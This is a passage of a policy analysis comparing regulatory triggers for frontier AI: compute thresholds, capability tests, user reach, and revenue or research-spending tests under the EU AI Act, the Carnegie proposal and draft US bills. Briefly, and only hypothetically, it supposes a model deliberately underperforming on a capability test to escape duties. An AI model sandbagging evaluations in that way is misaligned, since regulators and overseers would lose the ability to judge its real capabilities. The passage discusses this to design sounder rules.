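| Birch | 9.0 × 10^24 | Above it | No duties | Full duties, if somebody tests it | Full duties after the test |
| Dogwood | 3 × 10^26 | Above it | Full duties from the start | Full duties, but only after the test | Security during training, full duties after the test |

A compute threshold alone misclassifies both Alder and Birch. Relying only on a capability trigger would classify Alder correctly, but it would catch Birch only if the law required all developers to test their models or Birch's developer volunteered to do so. Transformer argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. A capability trigger also leaves Dogwood unprotected during training, which would take about three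 months on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Someone could steal a nearly finished copy in that time.

The low threshold costs more in testing but saves on the full duties. Suppose 100 developers each train one model above it in a year, ten of the models are dangerous, and a test costs $500,000. The test identifies eight of the ten and wrongly flags five of the 90 harmless ones, so 13 developers have the full duties. Testing costs $50 million, but if the full duties cost each developer $15 million a year, as in the earlier example, sparing the other 87 saves about $1.3 billion. The rule misses two dangerous models, and would miss five if weak testing or deliberate underperformance let three more pass.

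For that reason, a reassuring test result shouldn't free the very largest models from every duty. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access to AI and apply the highest tier that any measure indicates, so compute sets a minimum and tests for dangerous abilities can only raise it. A two-stage law could similarly require incident reporting and protection against theft for any model above 10^26 operations, whatever its test results. Dogwood would still have some duties even if it did badly on the test on purpose.

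A small biological model such as Evo 2, trained with less than half the compute set as this rule's threshold, would still be exempt from testing unless the law also had a separate, lower threshold for biological models, like the one in Biden's order. Lowering the threshold that far for all models would also subject many small language models to testing.

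## Users, revenue and research spending as triggers

Training compute and capability tests both concern the model itself. A law can instead impose duties based on how many people use a model (a reach trigger) or on facts about the company behind it, such as revenue or research spending (an entity trigger). American laws have so far used company size mainly to spare smaller developers, as California does with its $500 million revenue condition. Some researchers would make entity triggers the main basis for regulation.

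### Popular models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to having a reach trigger. Two of the Annex XIII criteria for designating a model concern its users, and one of them presumes high market impact at 10,000 business users. Reaching that number doesn't impose any duties by itself, because Recital 111 in the Act's preamble calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria. The number is also easy to reach because it counts businesses to which a model "has been made available". A cloud company could reach it on a model's first day by offering the model to 10,000 business customers, even if none of them used it.

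It is unclear whether popularity alone could justify designation. The preamble treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. A developer could therefore argue that a popular but mediocre model can't pose such a risk. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre.

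Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view has little effect in a single conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it. The model doesn't have to be advanced to do this. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think harms of this kind are almost certainly happening already.

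Some of the duties that follow designation, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, do nothing about its political slant. Röttger and colleagues reply that developers could add bias tests to the risk reports that the Code of Practice calls for. A separate, lighter set of duties for popular models would probably work better.

### Counting users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but not people who only read AI-written articles, since otherwise almost every internet user would count towards every major model. Each month, companies that offer access to a model would report how many registered users had sent it more than a set number of requests. For services without registration, they would count IP addresses, which is less accurate because one person can use several.

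These reports would come from every company that offers the model to a large number of users, not just its developer. If a developer has 2,000 business customers that build products on its model, and each has 5,000 users, the developer sees only 2,000 users, but the businesses have 10 million in total. If the businesses report too, the regulator's total is 10,002,000. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible, and counting the 2,000 businesses as well as their users does make little difference. But someone who uses several products built on the same model is counted once for each, so if the average person used two, the true number would be only about 5 million.

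The developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people use it. Under the proposal, companies that host copies would report how many users they have, even if those users were all employees, and the regulator would add up the figures. People who run a copy for themselves wouldn't count, because Röttger and colleagues think they are too few to matter and that it would be impractical to make them report. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring bias, but it makes the total a poor guide to misuse, since a criminal has good reason to prefer a private copy.

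Public data can't supply the missing user numbers. One downloaded copy of a model might serve a million people or nobody. Surveys can't supply them either, because people may know that they use ChatGPT but often don't know which model answers them. The Act also applies to individual models, so if a company's 12 million users were spread evenly over three versions, each would have 4 million, and a threshold of 5 million would miss all three unless the law counted them together.

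Nobody yet has the data to choose a threshold, so Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies start reporting several months before officials set one. They would require reports from companies with at least a few thousand users, probably hundreds of companies. They would treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. By comparison, the EU's threshold for very large online platforms is 45 million users. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

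### The Carnegie proposal

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should mainly target large developers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. By their count, five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. The duties could range from disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants face.

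Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than from any feature of a model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug that has left the factory doesn't usually change in this way. American law therefore regulates many banks according to their size but approves drugs one by one.

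Internal use matters for the same reason. A company might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets or to build its next model, and the risk would depend partly on what else the company connected it to. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is alone, and a compute threshold might cover only the agent.

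Definitions based on models also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Training compute could also become harder to count, because if a model keeps learning after release, lawmakers will have to decide whether the computation behind every answer counts as training. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, its successor may fall below the threshold. A spending test avoids these problems. It also lets a law require reports at regular intervals, so nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one.

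Spending thresholds can also become outdated. A company that spends $100 million a year on AI research would pass $1 billion in about two years if its spending tripled each year, as OpenAI's spending on computing does. The $1 billion threshold might then cover many companies well behind the frontier.

The argument about conduct supports broad duties for developers more strongly than it supports a spending trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a law could apply to any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations and regulate everything risky that developer does. Such a law would cover internal use and the theft of algorithms, but it would still have the problems of counting compute.

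### Small laboratories and rich companies

Bommasani and colleagues call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because a small company can build a dangerous model, and they give DeepSeek as an example. They add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by ordinary measures such as number of employees. Thresholds based on such measures can also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

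A test based on AI research spending resolves the second part of this objection, because a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales doesn't spend $1 billion developing general-purpose AI. But the test could still miss an efficient laboratory like DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3's training run cost about $4.6 million on the H100 assumptions used earlier, and even with salaries and experiments, such a laboratory could stay far below $1 billion a year. Its models may also have weaker safeguards. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites US government tests in which DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than comparable ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

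Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. They would still want special rules for the leading developers, whose models would probably pose new dangers first. They admit that for everyone else "we do not have any very good answer". They suggest heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and warn that strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

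A large developer might also try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, because several areas of law already treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that the split would be obvious. The law would still need careful drafting. The July version of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives adds up spending by affiliates, but it defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition leaves out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, probably by mistake.

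### Revenue or spending

Revenue and research-spending triggers can give opposite results for the same company. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A revenue trigger would not have covered the company, however much it spent on research.

Proposals have also begun to count spending. In 2025 Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested thresholds of roughly $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic's 2026 framework raised the revenue figure but kept research spending as an alternative, so a start-up with no sales can still qualify if it spends enough on research and meets the compute test.

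In Congress, the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also set a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, a developer must spend $1 billion on AI development over three years to fall in the middle tier. That averages $333 million a year, a third of the Carnegie figure. The tier also has a revenue condition, so a developer with no revenue stays in the lowest tier whatever it spends.

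The bill counts spending on security and evaluation towards the $1 billion, so a developer that spends more on safety reaches the middle tier sooner. The effect is probably small, but lawmakers could avoid it by leaving those costs out. None of these federal tests is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

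### Four companies

Four invented cases show how the triggers differ. The money figures are annual.

- A leading laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses it only for its own research. The laboratory earns $5 billion and spends $4 billion on AI research.
- A small company runs a chatbot with 20 million monthly users on a model trained with 5 × 10^23 operations. It earns $80 million and spends $30 million on AI research.
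- A start-up with no revenue spends $1.5 billion on AI research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which it hasn't released.
- A company openly releases a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and hundreds of other companies host it. The developer earns $40 million and spends $300 million on AI research.

The table applies two compute thresholds, a threshold of 5 million monthly users, the $500 million revenue test and the Carnegie spending test.

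| Case | Compute above 10^25 | Compute above 10^26 | Over 5 million users | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased internal model | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Popular small model | Missed | Missed | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Start-up with no revenue | Covered | Covered | Missed | Missed | Covered |
| Open-weight release | Covered | Missed | Unknown until the hosts report | Missed | Missed |

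No single trigger covers all four cases. A law triggered by either 10^25 operations or 5 million users would, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes has little reason to cover the small chatbot. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations covers the other three, so a spending test would add no further cases.

That changes if the laboratory finds a way to train an equally capable internal model with 8 × 10^24 operations. The model would then fall below both compute thresholds, but the laboratory would still meet the revenue and spending tests because it is as large as before. This is the strongest case for an entity trigger, and it is realistic because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling quickly.

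Entity triggers work worst for the open-weight release. The developer is too small to meet either the revenue or the research-spending test. Even if it had been large enough at release, its finances would not matter much once the weights were public, because other people would still have copies if it later shrank or went bankrupt.

### When each trigger is known

Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can't reasonably follow rules on training data if it learns only after release that they apply. The triggers differ a great deal in how early a developer can tell whether rules apply to it and in who can check this.

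| Trigger | When the developer knows | Who can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the planned size and data | A regulator with chip and cloud records | Efficient models, small specialised models and heavy inference |
| Users | After release, sometimes months later | A regulator that collects reports from the companies hosting the model | Internal models and private copies |
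| Revenue | After the accounting year ends | Auditors and tax authorities, or anyone if the company is listed | Laboratories with little or no revenue |
| AI research spending | From the yearly budget, with a final figure after the year ends | Auditors, if they can tell which projects count | Cheap but dangerous models |

The Carnegie text counts planned spending so that the law can apply before the money is spent. Companies can understate planned spending more easily than past spending, but a company that budgeted $950 million and then spent $1.2 billion would still be covered the next year.

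The FRONTIER Act counts only spending from the previous 36 months, totaled on the first day of each month. A developer that newly qualifies for the middle tier then has at least 90 days to publish its safety framework. A new company that spent $100 million a month and had enough revenue would reach $1 billion in spending after ten months. With the 90 days added, it would have about 13 months before it had to publish a framework, long enough to train and release its first frontier model.
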